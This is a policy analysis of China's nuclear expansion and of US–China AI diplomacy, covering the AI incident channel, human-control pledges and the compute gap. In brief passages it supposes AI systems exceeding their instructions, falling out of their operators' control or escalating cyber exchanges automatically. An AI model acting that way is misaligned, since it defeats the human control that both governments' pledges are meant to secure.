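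American forecasts of China's arsenal have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the Pentagon's intelligence agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, which was far too high. In 2020 the forecast was that the stockpile would double in ten years, but by the Pentagon's own count it doubled in about two. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues that the Pentagon has a bad record of judging the growth of China's arsenal, and quotes an American commander who said that China had outpaced every previous estimate.

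China's supply of nuclear material is a partial check on forecasts of its arsenal. Kristensen and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that China had about 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2.9 tonnes of plutonium for weapons, perhaps enough for 1,000 warheads. To build many more, it would have to produce more material. Two reactors at Xiapu, on China's south-east coast, could by some estimates yield more than 330 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year, but they are behind schedule and China says they are for civilian use. A stockpile of 1,000 warheads by 2030 is therefore possible, but the Pentagon's earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035, which it stopped repeating after 2022, depends on many things that nobody outside China knows.

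### Silos, submarines and bombers

In 2021, outside researchers used satellite photographs to find three fields of missile silos in China's northern deserts. China had begun building them in March 2020. There are 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin, all for solid-fuel missiles that can reach the United States. China is also adding 30 silos for its older liquid-fuel DF-5 missiles.

The Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 of the 320 desert silos. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that FAS has not found enough evidence in satellite images to confirm this, though American intelligence may have other sources. Some silos had lids that did not work properly, which the Pentagon blames on corruption in weapons procurement.

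An empty silo can still be useful to China if the United States has to target it. If American planners could not tell which of the 320 silos held missiles and aimed two warheads at each, they would need 640 warheads. The United States has about 1,770 warheads deployed, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026), so the attack would use more than a third of them, and many would hit empty silos.

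China's other forces have grown less. Its six missile submarines carry 12 missiles each. The new JL-3 missile can reach the north-western United States from China's northern waters, but not from the South China Sea, where the submarines are based. They are also noisier than American or Russian submarines, and China has been slow to start building a quieter class. FAS estimates that 20 H-6N bombers have a nuclear role, each carrying one ballistic missile. China is still developing a longer-range stealth bomber.

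### From warning to launch

Silos cannot move, but China could save the missiles inside them by firing before an attack arrives. The Pentagon calls China's version of launch on warning an "early warning counterstrike", and thinks China probably made progress towards it in 2024. It would work roughly as follows:

1. An infrared satellite detects the heat of an enemy missile. The Pentagon reports that Chinese satellites can do this within 90 seconds of launch.
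2. A command centre receives an alert within three to four minutes.
3. Large radars on the ground pick up the missile while it is still thousands of kilometres away and check the satellite's warning.
4. China's leaders decide whether to retaliate and send the order.
5. Crews fire their solid-fuel missiles, which need no fuelling, before the enemy warheads land.

If enemy missiles took 30 minutes to arrive, radars confirmed the attack after 15, and Chinese crews needed 5 minutes to fire, China's leaders would have at most 10 minutes to decide whether to launch.

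If the system worked, an attacker would destroy only empty silos, whereas in the CSIS model for 2025 the attacker destroys all the silo missiles. An American president who knew that China would launch the missiles before they could be hit would also have less reason to strike first in a crisis.

The danger is that China's leaders could launch missiles in response to a false alarm. Suppose that in a given year the chance of a real American attack is 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a convincing false alarm is 1 in 1,000. About ten in every eleven alarms would then be false. Leaders who waited for an explosion before retaliating would discover the mistake, but leaders who had to decide within 10 minutes might not, and they could not recall their missiles.

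Korda notes that by checking satellite warnings against radar, China would be doing much what the United States and Russia do. This guards well against a fault in one kind of sensor. It helps less when a real missile is not part of a nuclear attack, because both kinds of sensor would correctly detect a launch. China's leaders would still have to judge whether the missile was part of a test, carried a conventional warhead or was the start of a nuclear war.

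Rocket Force exercises suggest that China is preparing to fire quickly. In December 2024 the force launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, and *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) mentions a similar test in September 2023. In a 2021 exercise that Kristensen and colleagues describe, officers told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. Its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of evacuating. Nobody outside China knows whether the unit had a nuclear role. Kristensen and colleagues caution that such drills may be practice for firing quickly in a crisis, not necessarily for firing on warning.

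Launch on warning also requires warheads on the missiles, and China still stores nearly all of its warheads separately. Kristensen and Korda of the Federation of American Scientists estimate that at most 34 were deployed in January 2026. They doubt that Xi, who has removed several Rocket Force commanders for corruption, would trust the military with warheads in normal times. If they are right, China would probably mount the warheads on missiles during a crisis, when its leaders would be most inclined to believe a false alarm.

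The United States is poorly placed to condemn this, because it keeps its own silo-based missiles ready to launch on warning and describes the practice as stabilising.

### Why China is building

Zhang argues that China's nuclear strategy has stayed the same while its main enemy has changed. In the 1960s, planners assigned each new missile a set of targets. The DF-3, for example, was meant for Soviet cities and American bases in Japan and the Philippines. After border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969, China redirected the programme against Moscow and rushed the DF-3's warhead into production before testing it. In the 1980s, once it could retaliate against Soviet cities, China stopped expanding the force and producing nuclear material. It had almost no means of retaliating against the United States, then almost an ally. After 2011, Zhang writes, China's leaders came to see the United States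 as the main adversary, and they set the scale of the new force during Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016.

This helps to answer Tong Zhao's question of why China did not build up its nuclear forces in response to the American missile defence decisions of 1983 and 2002. In both years American defences mattered less to Beijing because it did not regard the United States as its main enemy. But this answer also partly supports Zhao's view, because if the same American weapons alarm China only when relations are bad, how weak China feels depends partly on politics.

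*The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Hiim, Fravel and Trøan, 2023), which Cheng cites, draws attention to the mixing of conventional and nuclear forces. In a security dilemma, steps that one country takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. The dilemma becomes entangled when conventional weapons threaten nuclear ones. For example, the United States might want precise missiles to defend Taiwan, and China might fear that they could also destroy its nuclear launchers. Preparations for a conventional war could then lead both countries into a nuclear arms race.

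The location of the silo fields fits this account well, since they lie beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles. The DF-26 raises a related problem because its nuclear and conventional versions are hard to tell apart. China has about 300 DF-26 launchers, and one brigade, at Korla in Xinjiang, reportedly has both nuclear and conventional missions. Cheng cites work by David Logan suggesting that Americans tend to see such mixing as deliberate, while Chinese experts often do not.

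Zhao thinks Xi wants Washington to accept China's rise, but other analysts think China is seeking a more specific kind of political leverage. Gerald Brown, whom Cheng also cites, thinks China wants to discourage foreign intervention and give itself more freedom to act in a war over Taiwan. The Pentagon similarly believes that Beijing increasingly wants its nuclear weapons to limit outside involvement in a conventional war, and that it is probably seeking warheads with yields below 10 kilotons.

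Beijing has sometimes displayed its weapons as a government seeking leverage might. At a parade in September 2025, it showed land-, sea- and air-launched nuclear missiles together for the first time. But it has barely acknowledged the silos, by far the largest part of the build-up, even though it must have known that foreign satellites would see them.

The distribution of warheads favours the second-strike account. By the FAS count, about two-thirds are for intercontinental missiles and only about a sixth are for the DF-26. If China were mainly interested in fighting a limited nuclear war in Asia, it would probably have put more into regional weapons. Leverage could still be a motive, because a force that can reliably destroy American cities might also deter Washington from defending Taiwan.

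### Has China become more open?

As its arsenal has grown, China has revealed little more about it. China stopped reporting its stock of separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency after 2017. Liang points out that even China's 2025 white paper neither acknowledges the build-up nor explains the reasoning behind it. In April 2026 China told other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty how its forces would go on alert and retaliate, but it had been saying the same since its defence white papers of the 2000s.

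Other nuclear states have become more secretive too, so China's silence is less unusual than it was. Britain announced in 2021 that it would stop publishing the size of its stockpile, and the United States and Russia no longer exchange figures under New START. Even so, China has not yet shown the greater openness that the asymmetry explanation predicted.

### Two missiles in the Pacific

In September 2024 China fired an unarmed DF-31B intercontinental missile from Hainan island about 11,000 km into the Pacific, landing near French Polynesia. It was China's first such test over the open ocean since 1980. Beijing notified the United States, France, Britain, Australia and New Zealand beforehand, but not Japan or the Philippines. American officials welcomed the notice and pressed for a permanent notification arrangement, or for China to join the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement under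 which countries announce missile launches. According to the US Department of Defense, Beijing showed "no appetite" for either.

On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine launched a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. According to Xinhua's *Chinese navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (2026), the navy called the launch routine annual training and said it had notified "relevant countries". This time they included Japan, but MarineLink's *China Alarms Other Pacific Powers With Missile Test* (2026) reports that Japan, Australia and New Zealand received only short notice. Washington complained that it had received only hours' notice, less than it expected from an established nuclear power, according to Frontado's *US says China gave only hours' warning before Pacific submarine missile launch* (2026).

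China did not name the missile it tested. A military expert quoted in Chinese state media thought it was probably a JL-3, which can reach the continental United States from Chinese coastal waters. Kristensen and colleagues believe it was the older JL-2, which lacks that range, and that this was its first full-range flight. Even so, a Chinese defence spokesman described the advance notice of the test as a sign of "openness and transparency", according to Global Times' *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026).

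With a couple of hours' notice, radar crews can tell that a launch is a test, but ships and aircraft have little time to move. China has now given some notice of two tests in a row and may be starting to do so regularly. This is still far short of the standing agreement it has had with Russia since 2009.

The timing of China's launch notices does not fit the political explanation well. In 2024, China gave a notice that Washington praised, only months after suspending nuclear talks over Taiwan. In 2026, it gave one that Washington criticised, less than two months after Xi and Trump had agreed in Beijing to improve relations. If political relations determined how well China gave notice, one would expect the reverse. The navy may be more secretive about its submarines than the Rocket Force is about a launcher on Hainan, but two launches are too few to be sure.

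Weakness does not explain the pattern either, since giving earlier notice of tests would reveal little. China also has a growing interest in a notification agreement. As it comes to rely on early warning, it will need to distinguish American tests from attacks, and an agreement requiring both countries to announce tests in advance would help it do so.

### Limits, and how far China is from parity

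China has not accepted any limit on its arsenal since the build-up began, and in its 2025 white paper it still insisted that the United States and Russia cut first. There were signs of movement in 2026, when quiet contacts took place over the arsenal and a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks was promised in Shenzhen. By then China was both stronger and on better terms with Washington, so either the asymmetry explanation or the political one could account for the change.

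Defenders of the asymmetry explanation can fairly object that China is still much too weak for its build-up to test the explanation. The United States has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, six times as many as China. (The more familiar total of just over 5,000 includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.) The gap in deployed warheads is far wider, with about 1,770 for the United States and no more than 34 for China. Even 1,500 Chinese warheads in 2035 would be less than half the current American stockpile.

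China would also find a limit particularly unwelcome at this stage of the build-up, because a freeze on warheads now would leave many of its expensive new silos empty. Once it has filled them, it would give up less by accepting a ceiling. Growing stronger might therefore make China less willing to negotiate at first and more willing later.

China has already caught up by one measure, though. Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 it had more launchers for intercontinental land-based missiles than either the United States or Russia. An equal ceiling on those launchers would no longer leave China behind, yet Beijing has shown no interest in one. It could reasonably object that many of its silos may be empty and that the ceiling would leave out America's superior submarines. American officials also look beyond a single count when they call China a nuclear peer. Thomas Bussiere, then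 deputy head of US Strategic Command, said in 2021 that the size of a stockpile mattered less than which weapons were in the field and how ready they were.

If readiness matters more than numbers, China could feel secure well before it had 3,700 warheads. It would need missiles that could survive or escape a first strike, which depends on its early-warning system and on what the United States builds. Zhang expects the size of China's build-up to depend in large part on American missile defences and weapons for destroying nuclear forces. A large Golden Dome could leave China feeling weak even with 1,000 warheads, in which case its refusal to accept limits would still fit the asymmetry explanation.

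Whether China will agree to exchange missile-launch notices with the United States is a fairer test for the next few years, because such an agreement does not require parity. China already has one with Russia, whose arsenal is much larger. If China completes its silos and early-warning system and still refuses a similar agreement with the United States, its weakness will be a poor explanation for the refusal.

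## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

In September 2026 China agreed to set up a channel with the United States for warnings about incidents involving AI, though it has not agreed to give Washington regular notice of its missile launches. The two governments have also opened official talks on AI, and in 2024 they affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They have moved faster on AI than they ever did on nuclear arms, but much of what they have agreed is vague. They have not publicly explained what counts as an incident, and the source for the broadest promise, which covers military decisions in general, is a television interview.

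### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in California the previous November. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their technology industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

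The presidents themselves reached the one clear agreement of that period in Lima on 16 November 2024. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Erica Lonergan, 2026) quotes the American account, in which both men affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's foreign ministry included the same commitment in its own account.

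The promise required little change, since neither government had shown any wish to let a machine order a nuclear launch. Lora Saalman, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, called it an important point of convergence but saw signs that both countries were building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Both countries could do this and still keep the promise. If AI had interpreted the radar data and China's leaders had ten minutes to decide whether to launch, humans would still make the decision, but they might have little to base it on except the AI's assessment.

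### The agreement of September 2026

The United States and China decided at Trump and Xi's May 2026 summit in Beijing to resume talks. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the summit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". American plans became clearer on 21 July, when, according to Asia Times (2026), Reuters reported that an official AI dialogue was being prepared.

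Finance and trade officials began the talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's state visit in September. Lonergan writes that the Americans proposed a dialogue for notifying each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent said he wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". Washington has long asked China for more transparency about its nuclear forces, too. China's commerce ministry described the exchange as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), which explains why both governments called the meeting planned for November the "next" one.

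Trade talks are an unusual forum for discussing AI security. In Beijing, the foreign ministry's arms control department handles both AI and nuclear weapons, while in Washington several agencies share responsibility for AI. It helps that Bessent and He meet often and have easy access to their presidents, but neither commands the systems most likely to cause a military incident.

Trump and Xi endorsed the plan during the state visit of 23–25 September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed it. The American written version, a White House fact sheet that Lonergan quotes, closely matches the Chinese one, a list of outcomes from the state broadcaster, except in the name each uses for the technology.

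| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US artificial intelligence dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warnings | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |

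Neither version specifies which incidents would qualify. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

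In its account of the September talks, China went a little further than in its list of outcomes, saying that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI and that AI must stay under human control. But Trump said he did not want new guardrails, because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

The agreement is closer to the American approach than to China's usual one. A foreign journalist made this point to Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, on 28 September, saying that China had favoured broad cooperation among many countries, including ethical guidelines, whereas Washington wanted something limited to safety and warnings. Guo did not accept that China had changed its position, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. He said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, but that China was willing to keep in touch with Washington through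 an intergovernmental dialogue.

### "Super Intelligence" and "AI"

The White House said that the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese texts do not support this. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), an English-language bulletin on the agreement, uses "artificial intelligence", and the Chinese list uses the ordinary equivalent, 人工智能 (*rengong zhineng*). In November, Xinhua's Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting used 超级智能 (*chaoji zhineng*, "super intelligence") only when reporting Trump's remarks. Xi's remarks in the same account use 人工智能, so Beijing seems willing to translate Trump's term without adopting it.

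The difference between the two terms matters because "superintelligence" is used in more than one way. AI researchers normally use it for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, while the White House uses it for AI in general. Suppose a Chinese military drone controlled by fairly simple software strayed towards an American ship. This could be an "SI incident" worth a call under the White House's meaning, but not under the researchers'. Trump said that he and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without going into a specific definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

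This should be easier to fix than the disagreement over "strategic stability", because neither government has an obvious interest in keeping the term vague. The 2008 nuclear glossary handled similar problems by printing each country's meaning side by side.

### Did the November round take place?

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance it.

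It is unclear whether officials held the November round, and no outcome is known as of early December. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the round as due that month in a caption to a commentary by Gilad Abiri (2026). Abiri wanted the two governments to discuss next the steps developers must take before releasing a system, which is close to Bessent's idea of comparing tests.

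The presidents talked about AI in Shenzhen, and Washington could perhaps count that as the "exchange" it had promised by November. It would be a weak substitute, because even if presidents agree that testing matters, specialists still have to work out which tests to compare and how much to reveal about a model.

### Guardrails and military decisions in Shenzhen

According to BigGo Finance, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Xinhua does not mention guardrails in its account of the meeting. It reports that Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and that Trump named super intelligence, agriculture and energy as areas for more cooperation. The two presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship of "constructive strategic stability", but Xinhua does not say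 whether the plan will cover AI. AI is not among the four numbered points of the declaration they made with Vladimir Putin the same day.

Trump's position on guardrails is unclear. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he opposed international rules on the day of the meeting. This does not strictly contradict a bilateral guardrail, but without a text it is impossible to tell what he thinks he agreed to.

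The next day, Bessent told the American business channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a second part of the claim, that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

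This would cover far more than the 2024 promise, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but the wording is looser. A human can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, and Bessent did not say which actions are "major". A missile strike on a port would surely count, but an automated cyberattack that shut down the port's cranes might not.

No written statement from either government contains this agreement. In China's published account, Xi called for human control of AI in general, which is compatible with what Bessent said, but the account does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, but Beijing could deny having made the promise, and Washington would have no text to cite.

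### Confidence-building, not arms control

Lonergan, an American scholar of cyber conflict, argues that the dialogue and the incident channel are confidence-building measures, like those Washington and Moscow used during the Cold War to make their actions more transparent and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Lonergan does not consider them arms control because they would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of AI power, and they include no means of verification or enforcement.

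The distinction helps explain why the two governments could agree so quickly. To limit AI, they would have to decide what to count, such as chips, models or military uses, and find a way to check it. A warning channel only requires them to agree that some accidents are worth reporting. But a voluntary channel is easy to ignore, because a government that kept quiet about an incident would not be breaking any rule.

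Lonergan thinks both countries want AI's military advantages, including better intelligence, faster targeting and help with command decisions, but worry about its effect on decisions to use nuclear weapons. In a 2021 position paper, China warned that military AI could increase miscalculation, escalate conflicts and damage "global strategic balance and stability". Lonergan adds that Beijing also sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's security. That could complicate the channel, because Chinese officials might regard an American chatbot spreading political rumours in China as a serious incident, while Americans almost certainly would not.

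The promise of human control is harder to classify because it restricts what a government may do, as an arms limit would, but outsiders cannot verify it. It resembles China's no-first-use pledge in this respect, and Beijing has as much reason to doubt an American promise to keep humans in charge of AI as Washington has to doubt that pledge.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua proposals

Proposals from an unofficial dialogue include some of the detail missing from the official texts. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have convened American and Chinese experts on AI and national security since 2019, the year the main series of unofficial nuclear talks held its last meeting. AsiaOne reports that the experts' work helps inform official discussions.

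Two participants published their recommendations in early September, shortly before Xi's visit, in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The country under attack might be unable to tell any of these from a deliberate order and have only minutes to decide how to respond.

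Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed explicit red lines under which AI would never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. The two countries would also protect energy, finance and healthcare systems. Jiang also wanted a military hotline for AI incidents, because automated systems could escalate a cyber exchange before people had time to intervene. For example, an American defensive program might respond automatically to suspicious activity on its network, and a Chinese program could treat the response as an attack and retaliate.

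Jiang's most useful proposal may be a shared definition of "meaningful human control". He warned that without one, the two countries could use identical language to justify very different levels of machine autonomy. If an AI system proposed 1,000 targets during an eight-hour shift and one officer had to approve each of them, the officer would have less than 30 seconds per target. One government could call this human control because a person approved every strike, the other could object that nobody had time to examine the targets, and both could sincerely say they were keeping the promise Bessent described.

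A good definition would therefore have to cover what the human knows, how long they have to decide, and whether they can stop the system. These are factual questions, so specialists should be able to make progress on them. Armed forces may be less willing to accept the answers, since much of AI's military value comes from speed.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, though some official statements are close to them. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a United Nations meeting in June 2026 that weapons should remain under human control and that military AI could affect strategic stability. But China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, which gives the PLA a strong reason to use it more.

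### Would Beijing answer?

A warning channel is useful only if officials use it in an emergency, and China's record gives reason to doubt that its officials would. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. American officials believed it was there to spy, while Beijing said it was a weather balloon that had drifted off course. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined. China's defence ministry later said that Washington's behaviour had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

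Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University cited by AsiaOne, attributes the problem more to the Chinese system than to the current state of relations. She argues that its strict hierarchy discourages junior officers from acting on their own when they deal with Americans, and that nobody wants to speak to Washington until the top leaders have settled on a response, which she thinks "may take days if not longer". If she is right, better relations would not solve the problem, and an automated cyber exchange could end long before anyone in Beijing had permission to talk to Washington.

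The balloon incident is an imperfect guide to an AI incident. In 2023 the Americans wanted to talk about something embarrassing to China, after they had already shot it down. Bessent has described the new channel as a way for either country to warn the other promptly about an incident of its own. If an American system malfunctioned, the duty officer in Beijing would only have to receive a message and pass it up, without answering it, which demands much less of the Chinese hierarchy than the conversation the Americans wanted in 2023.

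A malfunction in a Chinese system would be harder to handle, because someone in China would have to admit the error to Washington quickly, before the leadership had agreed on an explanation. The two governments could make this easier by agreeing on the form of a warning in advance, so that an officer needed to send only the time, place and type of system involved. China has already agreed to notify Russia of missile launches, though those are planned events that its leaders have approved. Regular practice messages would show whether the AI channel worked, while revealing very little about either country's AI.

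### Applying the four tests

The four tests of convergence on nuclear weapons also work for AI, with one adjustment. The nearest equivalent to acknowledging mutual vulnerability would be admitting that neither country can fully protect itself from the other's AI systems, whether they attack on purpose or by mistake. Both governments speak of shared risks, but that is a weaker statement, because both could fear an uncontrolled AI system while each still hopes to gain a decisive military advantage from AI. Acknowledging shared risks is also much easier for Washington, since it does not require the United States to accept China's ability to destroy its cities.

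| Test | AI, as of early December 2026 | Nuclear arms, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definition | **Not met.** The governments use different names for the technology, and neither "human control" nor "incident" has an agreed definition | **Not met.** Both use "strategic stability" without an agreed definition |
| Acknowledged mutual vulnerability | **Partly met.** Both acknowledge shared risks, but not that each is exposed to the other's AI | **Not met.** Both say a nuclear war cannot be won, but Washington has not acknowledged vulnerability to China |
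| Regular official talks | **Partly met.** They held talks in May 2024 and September 2026 and planned another round for November, but it is unclear whether it took place | **Not met.** Single meetings in 2008 and 2023 had no follow-up; the three-way dialogue with Russia is only a promise |
| Agreed limits or notifications | **Partly met.** They have agreed to set up an incident channel, without published rules for using it, and have accepted no limit on AI development | **Not met.** They have no bilateral limits and no standing rule on missile launch notices, though both signed the test ban treaty |

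## Does a near-equal position in AI change China's incentives?

China may have moved faster on AI than on nuclear arms because it is much closer to the United States in AI. If weakness explains why Beijing refuses nuclear limits, China should find agreements on AI easier to accept. But China is close only in what its models can do. It is about as far behind in the computing power needed to build and run them as it is in warheads.

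### A gap of months in models

Since 2023, American developers have built every model at the frontier of AI capabilities, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to fourteen months.

The latest figures are at the low end of that range or below it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reported that an independent tester scored the model at 55 when Moonshot launched it in October. That score was above those of the leading OpenAI and Google models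 and behind only that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at 58.

China has been further behind in hacking, which matters more to the two militaries. In a British and American government assessment in July, the previous Kimi model scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). In one of the tests, a model tries to turn a given software flaw into a complete working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, finds that on three simulated networks Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a model Anthropic had released about four months earlier. The institute concludes that open-weight models have improved at hacking but are about as far behind the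 frontier as in July, when it put the gap at four to seven months.

All these comparisons leave out models companies have built but not released, so they could miss a larger American lead. How much a few months matter also depends on the pace of progress. If progress is steady, China will soon have whatever the United States has today, but if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the leader could use those months to pull away.

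### A gap of seven to one in computing power

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022, and about 10% in China. That is a ratio of about seven to one, compared with six to one for warheads in the two countries' military stockpiles.

Individual companies and sites show a similar imbalance. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu combined. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, has an AI data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

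China also depends heavily on foreign chips. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a third of China's total. The true amount could be less than half or more than twice that estimate. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

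Chinese factories cannot soon replace these chips. In 2026 Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia, and that figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia in 2028 to have 11 times as much usable high-speed memory as Huawei and to get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia an advantage of about 100 to 1.

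Chinese companies have kept up despite this partly through distillation, training a model on the answers of a more capable one. That method makes them depend on the companies they are trying to catch, and OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking it. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), this is partly why the Chinese company Z.AI missed its planned November release of a new flagship model.

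### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies can also use advanced American chips by renting computing power in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. A subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is Chinese.

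The threshold is low, at roughly 760 H100s, and it applies to the combined total of data centres that are linked to work as one. Operators already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned, because the US government fears that other buyers will pass the chips on.

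Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times. Z.AI's delayed model might not appear until 2027. The gap between American and Chinese models may therefore soon widen.

### Why China's incentives might differ

China joined a nuclear order that others had already shaped. Wu Riqiang thinks China's leaders learned from the test ban talks that strong states propose limits once they have what they need. AI has few established rules, so China can help write new ones.

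Beijing seems to want that role. Mokry notes that the Chinese government devoted a chapter of its 2025 arms control white paper to "emerging fields", including AI, and called for an international framework for military AI. In its 1995 paper, the government mainly stressed China's own restraint, but it now calls China a "key promoter of international arms control". Mokry expects China to be assertive in new fields and guarded about nuclear weapons.

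This contrast within a single white paper is good evidence that Beijing treats the two subjects differently, but near-equality in AI may not be the reason. The same chapter covers outer space, where China began campaigning for rules in the 1980s, when it was far weaker than the United States. Beijing may prefer to negotiate before its rivals have built something they will not give up.

A country that is nearly equal in AI also has less weakness to hide. The Chinese company Moonshot has published its best model, and British officials have tested it themselves, which is more openness than any nuclear state has shown about a warhead.

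But a published model does not reveal how many chips its developer has or where they came from. China still has good reason to hide this, because disclosing it honestly would help Washington find the smugglers and foreign data centres that supply China. A country with a small missile force faces a similar danger if it publishes its missile count.

Fear of accidents gives China another reason to cooperate. A Chinese AI system that escaped its operators' control could do great harm in China even if the United States did nothing. Beijing also worries that AI could weaken the Communist Party's hold on power. China would have these fears even if it were years behind in AI, so they could explain its cooperation whether or not near-equality affects its incentives.

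Chinese scientists may be able to press such concerns on the government. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that prominent scientists like Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo help shape policy. If so, AI scientists have an influence that Tong Zhao believes nuclear experts have lost under Xi. As with the nuclear dialogues, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the leaders are listening.

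### Why they might not

A freeze on computing power would preserve the American lead over China, much as a freeze on warheads would, and the ratio between the two countries is almost the same in both cases. Beijing could therefore raise the same objection to a freeze on computing power.

An equal ceiling on the computing power either country could put into a single project, set at the level of the largest Chinese projects today, would restrict American companies first and have little effect on China. Washington would probably reject it for that reason. The two governments would then be in the same deadlock as they are over warheads, with each preferring the kind of limit that suits its present position.

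Export controls also let the United States restrict China's supply of AI technology without China's consent, which it could never do with warheads. The controls work like an arms limit that applies only to China. As long as they are effective, the United States has less reason to offer Beijing anything in return for a negotiated limit.

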